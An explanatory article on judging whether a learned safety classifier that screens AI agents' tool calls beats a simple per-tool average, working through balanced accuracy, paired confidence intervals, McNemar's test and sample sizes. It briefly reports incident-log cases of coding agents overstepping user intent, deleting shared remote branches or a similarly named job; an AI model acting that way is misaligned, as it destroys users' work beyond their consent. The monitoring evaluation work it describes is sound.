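# Does a learned safety classifier beat a per-category average? Why small gaps in balanced accuracy are weak evidence

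## What is being compared, and how it is scored

A learned safety classifier is a model, trained on labelled examples, that predicts whether an action or a message is unsafe. Developers use such classifiers to supervise AI agents, which are language models that act through tools. Each action an agent takes, such as deleting a file, sending an email or running a shell command, is a tool call. The classifier gives each proposed call a risk score before it runs, and the surrounding system blocks the call if the score passes a threshold. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, new sessions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, run behind such a classifier by default on the Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026.

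A per-category baseline is a much simpler predictor that uses only an example's category. Its risk score is the share of training examples in that category that are unsafe. If the categories are types of action, such as "delete file" or "send email", the baseline is a per-action mean, a lookup table with one number for each type of action.

Suppose a team trains a classifier for tool calls and finds that the lookup table scores almost the same on the test set. The team wants to know whether the training helped. The classifier may have learned only that deletions are riskier than web searches, in which case the table does the same job with almost no computation. Or it may have learned more than that, and the test is too small or too poorly designed to show it.

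### What a table of tool names leaves out

The table gives every deletion the same score, so it can flag all deletions or none. To beat it, a classifier has to tell which deletions and which emails are unsafe. The evidence is in the call's arguments, the user's request and what happened earlier in the session. In *ToolSafe*, Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026) give all of these to their classifier, TS-Guard. One pattern they want it to catch is the "benign tool with risky arguments", where the tool is ordinary and the danger is entirely in what the agent passes to it.

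Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples from the company's incident log. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent issued a command to delete the remote branches, which other people may share. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent looked for the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Users often do want a branch or job deleted, so the name of the operation is little help in deciding whether to allow it. Anthropic runs a category rule before its classifier. Tools that cannot change anything, such as file reads and text searches, are on a fixed list and pass automatically. The classifier checks only the actions that simpler rules have not already allowed. The company's engineers reviewed the dangerous actions that the classifier had let through. In most cases it had recognised the dangerous operation, which is the easy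 part and could have been done with a per-category table, but it got wrong whether the user's consent covered that operation.

Some evidence suggests that a trained classifier can make distinctions of this kind. In *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) searched AgentHarm-Traj, a collection of 731 recorded agent steps, for cases in which the same tool with the same arguments was labeled "safe" in one context and "unsafe" in another. They found 16 such groups. TS-Guard's average risk score was 0.922 in the unsafe contexts and 0.413 in the safe ones, whereas a lookup by tool name would have given both the same score. The unsafe score was higher in 11 groups and equal in the other five. However, the groups contain only 69 steps from 39 interactions, and Demirkiran and Ernstberger do not claim to know which part of the context made the difference.

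### Sensitivity, specificity and balanced accuracy

Every prediction on a labelled test set falls into one of four cells. A true positive (TP) is an unsafe call that the predictor flags, and a false negative (FN) is an unsafe call that it misses. A true negative (TN) is a safe call that it lets through, and a false positive (FP) is a safe call that it flags. From these counts:

sensitivity = TP / (TP + FN), the share of unsafe calls that the predictor flags

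specificity = TN / (TN + FP), the share of safe calls that it does not flag

base rate = (TP + FN) / (TP + FN + TN + FP), the share of all calls that are unsafe

balanced accuracy = (sensitivity + specificity) / 2

Plain accuracy, the share of all calls that the predictor gets right, is misleading when unsafe calls are rare. If 1% of calls are unsafe, a rule that always answers "safe" is 99% accurate. Its sensitivity is 0% and its specificity is 100%, so its balanced accuracy is 50%. A rule that always answers "unsafe" also gets 50%, as does a coin toss on average. *Interpretable Bayesian Modeling for Multireader Multicase Studies* (Jacobs, Steffen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula for doctors reading chest X-rays, also so that a reader who merely exploits the imbalance between the classes scores at chance level.

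This happens with real classifiers. AgentDojo-Traj, another collection of agent steps, has 352 unsafe steps and 868 safe ones, so always answering "safe" is 71.1% accurate. Mou and colleagues report that Qwen3Guard-8B-Gen, a classifier built to moderate chat text, has an accuracy of 70.6% on it but a sensitivity of only 1.7%. Together these give a balanced accuracy of about 50%. The F1 score, a common alternative that averages sensitivity with the share of flagged calls that are unsafe, can make a classifier that flags too much look good. Most steps in AgentHarm-Traj are unsafe, and Demirkiran and Ernstberger show that flagging every one of them gives an F1 of 0.836 and a balanced accuracy of exactly 0.500.

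In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) recommend the measure for choosing between automated judges of language-model output. They derive it from Youden's J, an older index from diagnostic testing that equals sensitivity plus specificity minus one. The two measures always rank predictors in the same order. In one of their examples, 83 of 1,000 responses break a rule. Judge A catches 63 of the violations and wrongly flags 133 harmless responses, while Judge B catches 47 and wrongly flags 69. Judge B has the higher accuracy (90% to 85%), but Judge A has the higher balanced accuracy (81% to 75%).

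Whether A is the better judge depends on how much harm each kind of error does. A catches 16 more violations than B but raises 64 more false alarms. Balanced accuracy counts one missed violation as heavily as about eleven false alarms, because the test set has about eleven safe examples for every unsafe one. A team that blocks production deployments may want a quite different weighting. Collot and colleagues themselves advise reading the underlying error counts next to the score. Balanced accuracy also doesn't show what share of the positive results are false. *TRIAGE* (Fazilati, Rajabi and colleagues, 2026) gives the medical example of a screening test with 80% sensitivity and 87.5% specificity, used in a group where a fifth of the people are ill. Its balanced accuracy is 83.75%, yet almost four in ten of its positive results are false.

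### A lookup table that nearly matched a trained model

Demirkiran and Ernstberger built a lookup table for AgentDojo-Traj that recorded, for each exact tool name, whether most of its training steps were safe or unsafe. They tested it by cross-validation, splitting the data into five parts and predicting each part from the other four, and they kept all steps of one interaction in the same part. The table reached a balanced accuracy of 92.5%. TS-Guard's published accuracy and sensitivity on the same 1,220 steps give a balanced accuracy of 91.1%.

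This comparison does not show that the table is the better guard, because the table was trained on other AgentDojo steps, whereas Mou and colleagues trained TS-Guard on different datasets. For 40 of the 51 tool names in this benchmark, every step has the same label, so a table that includes the names already contains most of the answers. When Demirkiran and Ernstberger held out each of AgentDojo-Traj's four domains in turn, only 211 of the 1,220 steps used a tool that appeared in the table's training data, and the table's balanced accuracy fell to 65.8%. In that test, the table wrongly flagged 64 of the 868 safe steps, the same number as TS-Guard, but caught only 137 of the 352 unsafe steps, compared with 315 for TS-Guard.

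The same table can therefore seem to match a trained model or to be a poor substitute for one, depending on whether the tools in deployment are the same as those in the training data. Many teams have a fixed set of tools, so for them the first test is the relevant one and the baseline is worth building properly.

### Building a fair per-action mean

The rates have to come from the training data alone. If the team computes them on the test set, each test call's label contributes to its own prediction, and the rate for a tool that appears only once in the test set predicts that call's label perfectly. For both predictors, all steps from one interaction should be in the same set, either training or test.

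Rare tools need some care. A tool with a single training call, which happened to be unsafe, has a raw unsafe rate of 100%, and nobody should believe that number. The standard remedy is to shrink each rate towards the overall rate:

shrunk rate = (unsafe calls of this tool + m × overall rate) / (all calls of this tool + m)

This is the rate the tool would have if the team had also seen m imaginary calls of average riskiness. With an overall rate of 20% and m = 10, the tool with one unsafe call drops from 100% to 27%, while a tool with 40 unsafe calls out of 60 drops only from 67% to 60%. The widely used Python library scikit-learn provides a ready-made version called *TargetEncoder*. By default, it sets the amount of shrinkage from the data, using an empirical Bayes estimate. It gives any category absent from the training data the overall rate, which is the sensible choice for a new tool.

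The team should set the table's threshold the same way it set the classifier's. If it tuned the classifier's threshold for balanced accuracy on a separate labelled set, as Collot and colleagues recommend, it should tune the table's on the same set. If it has no such set and must reuse training data, it can predict each part of that data from rates learned on the other parts, which scikit-learn calls cross fitting. Otherwise, the rate used to predict each call would again be calculated partly from that call.

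For balanced accuracy, the best threshold for a table follows from a little algebra. Let U be the number of unsafe calls and S the number of safe calls, and let tool c account for u_c of the unsafe ones and s_c of the safe ones. A table that flags nothing has a sensitivity of 0, a specificity of 1 and a balanced accuracy of one half. Flagging tool c raises sensitivity by u_c/U and lowers specificity by s_c/S. Hence

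balanced accuracy = 1/2 + 1/2 × the sum, over all flagged tools, of (u_c/U − s_c/S)

Each tool adds its own term regardless of the others, so the best table flags exactly the tools whose term is positive, those with u_c/U > s_c/S. These tools are more common among unsafe calls than among safe ones. Rearranging the condition gives u_c/s_c > U/S, which means that a call of this tool has higher odds of being unsafe than calls in general, so the tool's unsafe rate exceeds the base rate. The right threshold is therefore the base rate rather than the usual 50%, unless half of all calls are unsafe.

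The result also holds without categories. *When Does Synthetic Data Augmentation Improve Score-Based Imbalanced Classification?* gives the same proof for predictors that use any kind of input, and *Correcting Class Imbalance in Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Tabular Classification* (2026) tests the result with TabPFN, a pretrained neural network for tabular data. On one dataset, with the base rate set in turn to 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%, the best threshold for balanced accuracy was close to the base rate each time. A classifier with calibrated probabilities can therefore lose as much balanced accuracy from a 50% threshold as a table of per-category averages can.

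Shrinking pulls a rate towards the base rate but never across it, so it changes no decision when the threshold is exactly the base rate. It matters when the threshold lies elsewhere, as a tuned one usually will, or when the team ranks calls by risk. A new tool is assigned the base rate, so if that is also the threshold, the tool is tied with it, and the team has to decide beforehand how to handle such ties. If new tools are about as risky as the rest, either choice gives the same balanced accuracy on average, and a cautious team can flag them.

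### Six tools, worked through

The following table is a constructed example with 500 calls, 100 of them unsafe (a base rate of 20%). It assumes that each tool has the same unsafe rate in the training and test data, which real data will only approximate. The rows run from the riskiest tool to the least risky. The last column gives the balanced accuracy of a lookup table that flags the tool in that row and every tool above it.

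| Tool | Unsafe | Safe | Unsafe rate | Share of all unsafe calls | Share of all safe calls | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete file | 40 | 20 | 66.7% | 40% | 5% | 67.5% |
| Send email | 20 | 20 | 50.0% | 20% | 5% | 75.0% |
| Shell command | 18 | 20 | 47.4% | 18% | 5% | 81.5% |
| Write file | 12 | 110 | 9.8% | 12% | 27.5% | 73.8% |
| Read file | 6 | 130 | 4.4% | 6% | 32.5% | 60.5% |
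| Web search | 4 | 100 | 3.8% | 4% | 25% | 50.0% |

Three tools have an unsafe rate above 20%: deletions, emails and shell commands. Flagging every call to them catches 40 + 20 + 18 = 78 of the 100 unsafe calls, a sensitivity of 78%. But 60 of the 400 safe calls are flagged too, so the specificity is 85%. The balanced accuracy is (78 + 85) / 2 = 81.5%, and no rule based only on the tool name can do better on these calls.

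Now suppose the team flags a tool only if its unsafe rate is above 50%. It then flags deletions but not shell commands or emails, whose rate is exactly 50%. Sensitivity is 40%, specificity is 95% and balanced accuracy is 67.5%. The badly set threshold alone lowers the table's balanced accuracy by 14 points. A classifier that scores 80% would appear to beat the table by 12.5 points, though it is 1.5 points worse than the same table with the right threshold. Plain accuracy would not reveal the problem, because it is slightly higher with the bad threshold (84.0%) than with the good one (83.6%).

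Published baselines are open to the same objection. Demirkiran and Ernstberger's lookup gave each tool its majority label, which amounts to a 50% threshold on data with a base rate of 28.9%. Most tool names in their data had only one label, so the threshold could have affected at most eleven, and their baseline was strong anyway. On data where more tools have mixed labels, the same threshold could make the baseline much weaker.

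The example also gives an idea of how much a classifier could gain over the table. The well-set table misses 22 unsafe calls (12 file writes, 6 reads and 4 searches) and flags 60 safe ones. If a classifier matched the table everywhere except on deletions, the riskiest tool, and judged those perfectly, it would stop flagging the 20 safe deletions. That would raise specificity by 5 points and balanced accuracy by 2.5, to 84.0%. Catching the 12 unsafe file writes without any false alarms would add 6 points, because each unsafe call counts for half a point of balanced accuracy and each safe call for an eighth.

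To measure this skill directly, a team can score each tool separately. Among deletions alone, the table flags everything or nothing, so it gets exactly 50%. Anything the classifier scores above that cannot come from the tool name. *Physics of Agents* (El, Paeng and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar approach to score predictions of how language-model agents change their opinions. Agents seldom change them, so a rule that copies the current opinion is usually right. The paper averages accuracy over four groups of cases, divided by whether the opinion changed and what it was afterwards, and the copying rule then scores exactly 50%.

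The arithmetic above treats the scores as fixed numbers, but they vary with both test-set noise and training noise. Test-set noise is the variation that comes from which examples are in the test set. Anthropic tested its classifier on 10,000 ordinary tool calls but only 52 real cases of an agent overstepping what its user wanted. The classifier missed 17% of those 52, or about nine, and one miss more or less would have moved the sensitivity by almost two percentage points. Training noise comes from random choices during training, such as the network's initial weights and the order of the data, which are set for each run by a number called the seed. A neural classifier has this noise, but a lookup table does not once its training data are fixed. Confidence intervals and paired comparisons on the same calls account for test-set noise, but measuring training noise requires training the classifier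 again with other seeds.

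## A worked example: a 0.4-point lead on 500 tool calls

Suppose the team now runs its trained classifier on the same 500 calls as the six-tool lookup table. The counts are as follows.

| Predictor | Unsafe calls caught (of 100) | Safe calls cleared (of 400) | Sensitivity | Specificity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 78 | 340 | 78% | 85% | 81.5% |
| Classifier | 79 | 339 | 79% | 84.75% | 81.875% |

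The classifier leads by 0.375 points, which most papers would round to 0.4. Each unsafe call is worth 0.5 points and each safe call 0.125. The classifier catches one more unsafe call than the per-category average but raises one more false alarm, so its lead is 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.375. If it had missed one more unsafe call, it would be 0.125 points behind. The two are tied in plain accuracy, with 418 correct answers each.

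### The standard error of one score

The standard error measures test-set noise as the standard deviation a score would have over repeated samples of 500 calls. For a share p of n independent examples, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting the standard error next to every evaluation score.

Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares, and they come from different calls, so their variances add. Taking the numbers of unsafe and safe calls as fixed,

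standard error = 1/2 × √( sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / unsafe calls + specificity × (1 − specificity) / safe calls )

For the lookup table this is

1/2 × √( 0.78 × 0.22 / 100 + 0.85 × 0.15 / 400 ) = 1/2 × √( 0.001716 + 0.000319 ) = 0.0226

or about 2.3 points. For the classifier it is 2.2 points. A 95% confidence interval is a range computed so that, over repeated sampling, it covers the true value 95% of the time. With the usual normal approximation, it extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the score, here about 4.4 points. The classifier's interval runs from 77.5% to 86.2% and the table's from 77.1% to 85.9%.

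The unsafe calls are only a fifth of the data but contribute 84% of the variance. A test set with thousands of safe calls but a few dozen unsafe ones can therefore give an imprecise estimate of balanced accuracy.

Demirkiran and Ernstberger's lookup table scored 1.4 points higher than TS-Guard on AgentDojo-Traj. The same formula gives TS-Guard's score alone an interval of plus or minus 1.8 points, even assuming the steps are independent.

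### Comparing the two on the same calls

If the classifier and the table had been tested on different calls, the variance of the gap between them would be the sum of their two variances. Miller gives this as the unpaired formula:

standard error of the difference = √( SE_A² + SE_B² )

Here it comes to 3.2 points, and the interval is 0.375 plus or minus 6.2.

But both predictors were scored on the same calls. Some calls are easy or hard for both, and this shared variation cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. A paired comparison therefore looks at discordant examples, the calls that one predictor gets right and the other gets wrong.

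| | Both right | Only classifier right | Only table right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 unsafe calls | 70 | 9 | 8 | 13 |
| 400 safe calls | 325 | 14 | 15 | 46 |

Miller's paired formula takes the difference between the two scores on each question and computes the standard error of those differences. With right-or-wrong answers, each difference is +1, −1 or 0. Let b be the number of calls in one class that only the classifier gets right, c the number that only the table gets right, and n the size of the class. The variance of the difference in that class's rate is

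( (b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)² ) / n

Miller divides by n − 1 where this formula divides by n, but the difference is negligible here. The variance is (0.17 − 0.0001)/100 = 0.001699 for the unsafe calls and (0.0725 − 0.000006)/400 = 0.000181 for the safe calls. The standard error of the difference in balanced accuracy is half the square root of their sum, or 2.2 points. The interval runs from −3.9 to +4.6 points.

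So the classifier could be almost four points worse than the table or more than four points better. The result also doesn't show that the two are equally good. That would require the whole interval to lie within an equivalence margin, a difference that the team had decided, before seeing the data, was too small to matter.

Pairing more than halved the variance. An unpaired test would need 2.1 times as many calls to be equally precise. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, credits a 2025 paper by Wang with showing that paired analysis can be several times more powerful. The benefit depends on how closely the two sets of answers agree, which Miller expresses through their correlation r:

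paired standard error = √( SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B )

In the example, r is about 0.53. Two predictors that made nearly the same mistakes would have a higher r and a narrower interval.

For this reason nobody can work out the interval from the two published scores. If the predictors in the example had disagreed on only two calls, one unsafe and one safe, their scores could have been the same, but the interval would be about plus or minus 1.0 points. If they had never both been wrong on the same call, it would be plus or minus 7.0 points. Even the narrowest of these intervals includes zero, so a reader can judge a lead this small without the details. For a lead of two or three points, the result depends on how many examples in each class the predictors disagreed on, and a paper that compares two classifiers should report those numbers.

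### Where the 46 disagreements fall

The classifier's 0.375-point lead is the difference between a gain on some categories and a loss on others, both much larger than the lead. Among deletions, emails and shell commands, all of which the table flags, the classifier clears 14 safe calls but also 8 unsafe ones, for a net loss of 2.25 points (14 × 0.125 − 8 × 0.5). Among file writes, file reads and web searches, none of which the table flags, it catches 9 unsafe calls but raises 15 false alarms, for a net gain of 2.625 points.

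The gain is hard to explain by tool names alone. The classifier flags 24 calls in the three low-risk tools, and 9 of them (37.5%) are unsafe. Even for file writes, the riskiest of the three, only 9.8% of calls are unsafe, so a classifier that flagged 24 file writes at random would be correct on about 2 of them. This classifier has learned something that the table lacks, but its balanced accuracy is nearly the same as the table's.

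The team could next try flagging a call if either predictor flags it. On these 500 calls, the combined rule would catch 87 unsafe calls and clear 325 safe ones, for a balanced accuracy of 84.1%. Its lead over the table is 2.6 points, with a paired interval from −0.3 to +5.6. That is more promising than the classifier's own lead, but the team thought of the rule after looking at the counts, so they would have to test it on new calls.

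### McNemar's test

McNemar's test is the standard significance test for comparing two classifiers on the same examples (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020, *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*). It uses only the examples on which the classifiers disagree. If both were equally accurate, each of these examples would be equally likely to favour either one, like a fair coin toss. The exact version of the test computes the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the observed one.

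The 17 discordant unsafe calls split 9 to 8, which is as even as an odd number can split. Every possible outcome is therefore at least as uneven, so the p-value is 1. The 29 discordant safe calls split 14 to 15, so their p-value is also 1. For a p-value below 0.05, the 17 unsafe calls would have to split at least 13 to 4, a nine-point difference in sensitivity, and the 29 safe calls at least 21 to 8, a 3.25-point difference in specificity.

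An approximate version of the test compares (b − c)²/(b + c) with a chi-squared distribution. *evalci*, a Python library for comparing evaluation results (Chandrahas, 2026), uses the exact test when there are fewer than 25 discordant pairs and the approximation otherwise. That rule would apply the exact test to the unsafe calls and the approximation to the safe calls, but with so few examples, a team may as well use the exact test for both.

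It should run the test separately for each class. Pooled over all 500 calls, the split is 23 to 23, but the pooled test compares plain accuracy, which weights every call equally. A classifier could win that test by clearing many more safe calls while missing more unsafe ones. The separate tests compare sensitivity and specificity, and the paired interval above is for their average, balanced accuracy.

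### Why overlapping intervals are the wrong test

Miller's formulas show that a common shortcut, calling a difference real only if the two scores' separate intervals do not overlap, is too strict. Those intervals stop overlapping when the gap exceeds 1.96 × (SE_A + SE_B), which is 8.8 points in the example. The unpaired interval for the difference excludes zero at 6.2 points, because it uses the square root of the sum of the squared standard errors, which is smaller than their plain sum. The paired interval excludes zero at about 4.2 points.

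If the lead were five points, with roughly the same standard errors, the two separate intervals would overlap by almost half their length. A reader who went by the overlap would dismiss the lead, but the paired analysis would find it statistically significant. So overlap alone doesn't show whether a lead is significant. If the separate intervals don't overlap at all, the paired interval also excludes zero, whatever the correlation. The classifier's 0.375-point lead is inconclusive because its paired interval includes zero, not because the separate intervals overlap.

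### How many calls would detect the lead

Power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size if it exists. Researchers commonly ask for at least 80%, with a 5% risk of a false positive when there is no difference. Miller's sample-size formula, adapted to balanced accuracy, is

calls needed = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / (true lead)²

V = 1/4 × ( d_u / base rate + d_s / (1 − base rate) )

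Here d_u is the share of unsafe calls on which the predictors disagree, 17% in the example, and d_s is the same share for safe calls, 7.25%. The values 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for the 5% risk and the 80% power. With a base rate of 20%, V is 0.235. For a true lead of 0.00375, the formula gives about 131,000 calls, more than 260 times the size of the original test, and 26,000 of them have to be unsafe.

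| True lead in balanced accuracy | Calls needed | Unsafe calls among them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.375 points | 131,000 | 26,000 |
| 1 point | 18,500 | 3,700 |
| 2 points | 4,600 | 920 |
| 3 points | 2,050 | 410 |
| 5 points | 740 | 150 |

With 500 calls, the smallest lead the team could detect with 80% power is about 6.1 points. If the team can choose which calls to label, unsafe calls are far more useful than safe ones. Adding 400 safe calls to the original test would lower the standard error of the difference from 2.17 to 2.12 points, while adding 100 unsafe calls would lower it to 1.6.

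The figure of 131,000 is for planning a new test and assumes that the true lead is 0.375 points. It doesn't measure how good the first test was. Card and colleagues warn against computing an experiment's power from its own observed result, because a small experiment's result is mostly noise. They advise calculating power for a range of plausible differences, as in the table above. Where no formula fits, they recommend simulation, which involves assuming a true difference and a rate of agreement, generating thousands of artificial test sets, running the planned test on each, and counting how often it finds a significant difference in the right direction.

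Miller's own example shows how sensitive such figures are to their inputs. Miller calculates that it takes 969 questions to detect a three-point difference between two models whose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and have a correlation of 0.5. That calculation uses 1/9 as the variance of the paired difference, but the stated assumptions give 1/12 + 1/12 − 2/24 = 1/12, for which 727 questions are enough. Miller's rule of thumb that new evaluations should have at least 1,000 questions is still sensible for differences of about three points, but 1,000 is far too few for a difference of 0.4 points.

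When an underpowered test produces a significant result, that result is misleading. Suppose the classifier's true lead is 0.375 points and many teams each test it on 500 calls like these. About 5.3% of them will find a significant difference, barely more than the 5% that would find one if there were no true difference. Nearly a third of the teams with significant results will find that the table is better, and the rest will report a lead for the classifier of at least 4.2 points, more than eleven times the true one. Card and colleagues, following Gelman and Carlin, call these errors of sign and magnitude. If only significant results are published, every published result from these tests will contain one of these errors.

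Card and colleagues found this risk in well-known benchmarks for language understanding. MRPC, which tests whether two sentences mean the same thing, has 1,725 test examples. They estimated that a new model would have to beat the best existing one by 1.62 points for the comparison to have adequate power, but the average improvement that papers claimed was 0.63 points. On SST-2, a sentiment benchmark with 1,821 examples, the required lead was 1.02 points and the average claimed improvement was 0.57. Most of the papers reported no significance test, so Card and colleagues used other published comparisons to estimate that 46% of the claimed improvements had adequate power and about 51% would have been significant. The MRPC and SST-2 test sets are more than three times the size of the one in this example, and the average improvements claimed on them were larger than 0.375 points.

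### When the normal approximation fails

All the intervals so far rely on the central limit theorem, by which an average of many independent values is approximately normally distributed. The approximation is poor when there are few examples, and worse when the rate is also close to 0 or 1. If a test set has only 20 unsafe calls and a classifier catches all of them, the formula gives the sensitivity a standard error of zero, even though 20 calls can't prove that the classifier never misses. For the same result, the Wilson interval, which is designed for proportions, runs from 84% to 100%.

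Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with known true accuracies and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true value. With 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals from the normal approximation did so 92.5% of the time. The true accuracies were spread evenly from 0 to 1, including the extremes where the approximation is worst, so the shortfall should be smaller for a sensitivity near 80%. The paper doesn't give a test size above which the approximation is safe, because that size depends on the case.

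The precision of balanced accuracy depends mainly on the size of the smaller class. In this example, only 100 of the 500 calls are unsafe, and sensitivity is estimated from those alone. The 95% interval for the classifier's 79% sensitivity is 71.0% to 87.0% by the normal method and 70.0% to 85.8% by the Wilson method. The endpoints differ by only about a point, which is too little to change the conclusion about whether a 0.375-point lead is real. The choice of method would matter much more with 15 or 20 unsafe calls.

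#### The paired bootstrap

The bootstrap imitates repeated sampling by drawing from the test set. The team would draw 100 calls at random from the 100 unsafe ones, putting each back after drawing it, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. It would draw 400 from the safe calls in the same way. Each drawn call would keep both predictors' answers, which preserves the pairing. The team would then compute the difference in balanced accuracy, repeat the procedure 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

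Drawing within each class keeps the numbers of unsafe and safe calls at 100 and 400, whereas drawing from all 500 together would let them vary from one draw to the next. When the classes are fixed, the bootstrap has the same variance as the paired formula and gives almost the same interval, about −3.9 to +4.6, so it doesn't independently confirm the formula's result. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for ordinary averages and reserves it for complicated estimators or sampling schemes. For example, it is convenient for AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe call gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen safe one.

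Bootstrapping doesn't solve the problem of small samples. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations, bootstrap intervals also contained the true value too rarely. One reason is that resamples can only repeat calls already in the sample. Suppose the predictors disagree on only three calls, all unsafe, and the classifier is right on all three. No resample can then contain a call that favours the table, so the interval never extends below zero. McNemar's exact test gives a p-value of 0.25 for the same three calls.

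#### Bayesian intervals

A Bayesian analysis begins with a prior distribution over the unknown rate and updates it with the counts. With a flat prior, which treats all rates from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the updated distribution of the sensitivity is a Beta distribution with parameters TP + 1 and FN + 1. That of the specificity has parameters TN + 1 and FP + 1. In *Evaluation of classification performance on small, imbalanced datasets* (2010), Brodersen, Ong and colleagues derive the distribution of balanced accuracy from these two. They published the result that year as *The balanced accuracy and its posterior distribution* (2010). The probability density at a balanced accuracy of x is

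2 × ∫ p(2x − z; TP + 1, FN + 1) × p(z; TN + 1, FP + 1) dz, for z from 0 to 1

where p is the Beta density. The integral runs over every specificity z, and 2x − z is the sensitivity that would bring the average to x. In practice it is easier to draw a sensitivity and a specificity at random from their Beta distributions, average them and repeat this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the averages is the interval. Brodersen and colleagues recommend reporting this distribution in place of an average and standard error across the parts of a cross-validation. Tran, Ong and Wolf (2018), in *Combining active learning suggestions*, extend the measure to more than two classes, which would suit labels such as "safe", "risky" and "forbidden".

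For the classifier in the example, the interval runs from about 76.9% to 85.6%, roughly half a point lower at both ends than the normal interval. The flat prior pulls both rates slightly towards 50%, and the pull is stronger when there are fewer examples.

This interval is for one predictor. To get one for the difference, the team needs the paired counts again. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a paired Bayesian model, after finding that every non-Bayesian method they tried fell well short of its nominal coverage in small paired comparisons. Their model is somewhat elaborate, but the four counts in each row of the disagreement table allow a simpler one, which puts a flat prior on the shares of the four outcomes. Bowyer and colleagues do the same with the four cells of a confusion matrix when they compute intervals for F1. For the example, the simpler model gives an interval from about −3.9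 to +4.7 points.

The same calculation gives about a 56% chance, close to even odds, that the classifier's true balanced accuracy is higher than the table's. Many teams will find this probability easier to use than a p-value of 1, but it depends on the prior and on the assumption that the 500 calls are representative.

### Errors that the standard error leaves out

Recent work suggests that when papers report error bars, they are often too narrow. The formulas above assume that the calls are independent, but calls from the same session usually aren't. On one reading benchmark with several questions per passage, Miller found that accounting for this kind of grouping tripled the standard error. The formulas also leave out training noise, which could by itself move the score by more than 0.375 points.

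A team that trains ten classifiers and compares only the best of them with the table also needs to correct for having chosen among ten. Chandrahas made a similar correction when reanalysing the published accuracies of nine language models on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark with 14,042 questions. After correction for all 36 possible comparisons, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking, of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points, were not significant. The 0.8-point gap would have passed an uncorrected test, with a p-value of about 0.03. The answers to individual questions were not public, so Chandrahas had to use an unpaired test, and a paired test might find some of the three gaps significant. Even so, they are two to three times as large as the gap in the example and were measured on 28 times as many questions.

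The labels can also be wrong. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, examined evaluations in which one language model judges the output of another. When three judge models rated 141 responses from a safety benchmark, differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the result, while the wording of the prompt accounted for less than 0.5%. In this application and one on political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than those that included the choice of judge and prompt. The larger standard errors are meant for conclusions that should hold for other judges too. Messing notes that they are too cautious when only one fixed panel of judges is of interest.

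If a single language model decided which tool calls were unsafe, collecting 131,000 calls would reduce the sampling noise but not any bias in that model's labels. Using data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of model answers, Messing shows that the usual 95% intervals contain the true value less often as the number of examples grows.

Changing a single label can reverse the result. If a second reviewer decides that one of the nine unsafe calls that only the classifier caught was safe, the classifier's correct catch becomes a false alarm and the table's miss becomes a correct clearance. Both predictors then catch 78 of 99 unsafe calls, but the classifier clears 339 of 401 safe calls and the table clears 341, so the table leads by 0.25 points in balanced accuracy.

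## Mood tracking and gene experiments: averages that were hard to beat

In two other fields, predicting people's mood from phone data and predicting how cells respond when scientists alter a gene, learned models looked strong until researchers compared them with an average. This baseline is the same kind of rule as the lookup table of tool names. The category is a person in mood tracking, and in the gene experiments it is a particular gene or, more coarsely, all the cells with an altered gene.

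### Mood and the personal baseline

In the 2010s, many research groups tried to predict mood or stress from data that smartphones and watches collect automatically, such as location. In *Meaningless comparisons lead to false optimism in medical machine learning*, DeMasi, Kording and Recht (2017) reviewed how those groups tested their models. They searched Google Scholar for work published since 2010 with a word such as "stress", "mood" or "depression" in the title. They kept the peer-reviewed studies that used sensor data to predict self-reports collected repeatedly from the same people, and noted which baseline, if any, each study used.

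A population baseline predicts the most common state in the whole sample for everybody. A personal baseline predicts each person's own most common state, or their own average if the state is a number. Only about 23% of the publications reported a personal baseline. In the rest, a reader could not tell whether the model predicted anything about a person's mood beyond its usual level.

That omission matters because mood varies much more between people than it does within one person over time. According to DeMasi and colleagues, guessing each person's own average, which requires no phone data, explains over 80% of the variance in some mood measures.

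Their remedy is a measure called user lift:

user lift = error of the personal baseline − error of the model

For yes-or-no predictions, the error is the percentage of wrong answers. For numerical predictions, it is the root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared difference between prediction and report. A positive lift means the model is better than always guessing the person's usual state. DeMasi and colleagues recommend calculating the lift for each person, reporting how it varies across people, and testing whether its average exceeds zero.

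They tried this on two public datasets, StudentLife (15 students with enough data) and Friends and Family (31 people). From each day's GPS records they computed features such as the time spent at home, the number of places visited and how routine the day was. They then trained a separate model for each person. These models had much lower errors than the population baseline, but the comparison with the personal baseline looked like this:

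| Dataset and target | Personal baseline error | Model error | Average user lift | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StudentLife, stressed or not | 29.19% | 29.09% | 0.10 | 0.481 |
| Friends and Family, happy or not | 16.51% | 18.67% | −2.17 | 0.967 |
| Friends and Family, stressed or not | 25.17% | 23.35% | 1.82 | 0.240 |
| StudentLife, stress level | 0.75 | 0.78 | −0.03 | 0.988 |
| Friends and Family, happiness level | 0.81 | 0.83 | −0.02 | 0.999 |
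| Friends and Family, stress level | 1.10 | 1.13 | −0.03 | 1.000 |

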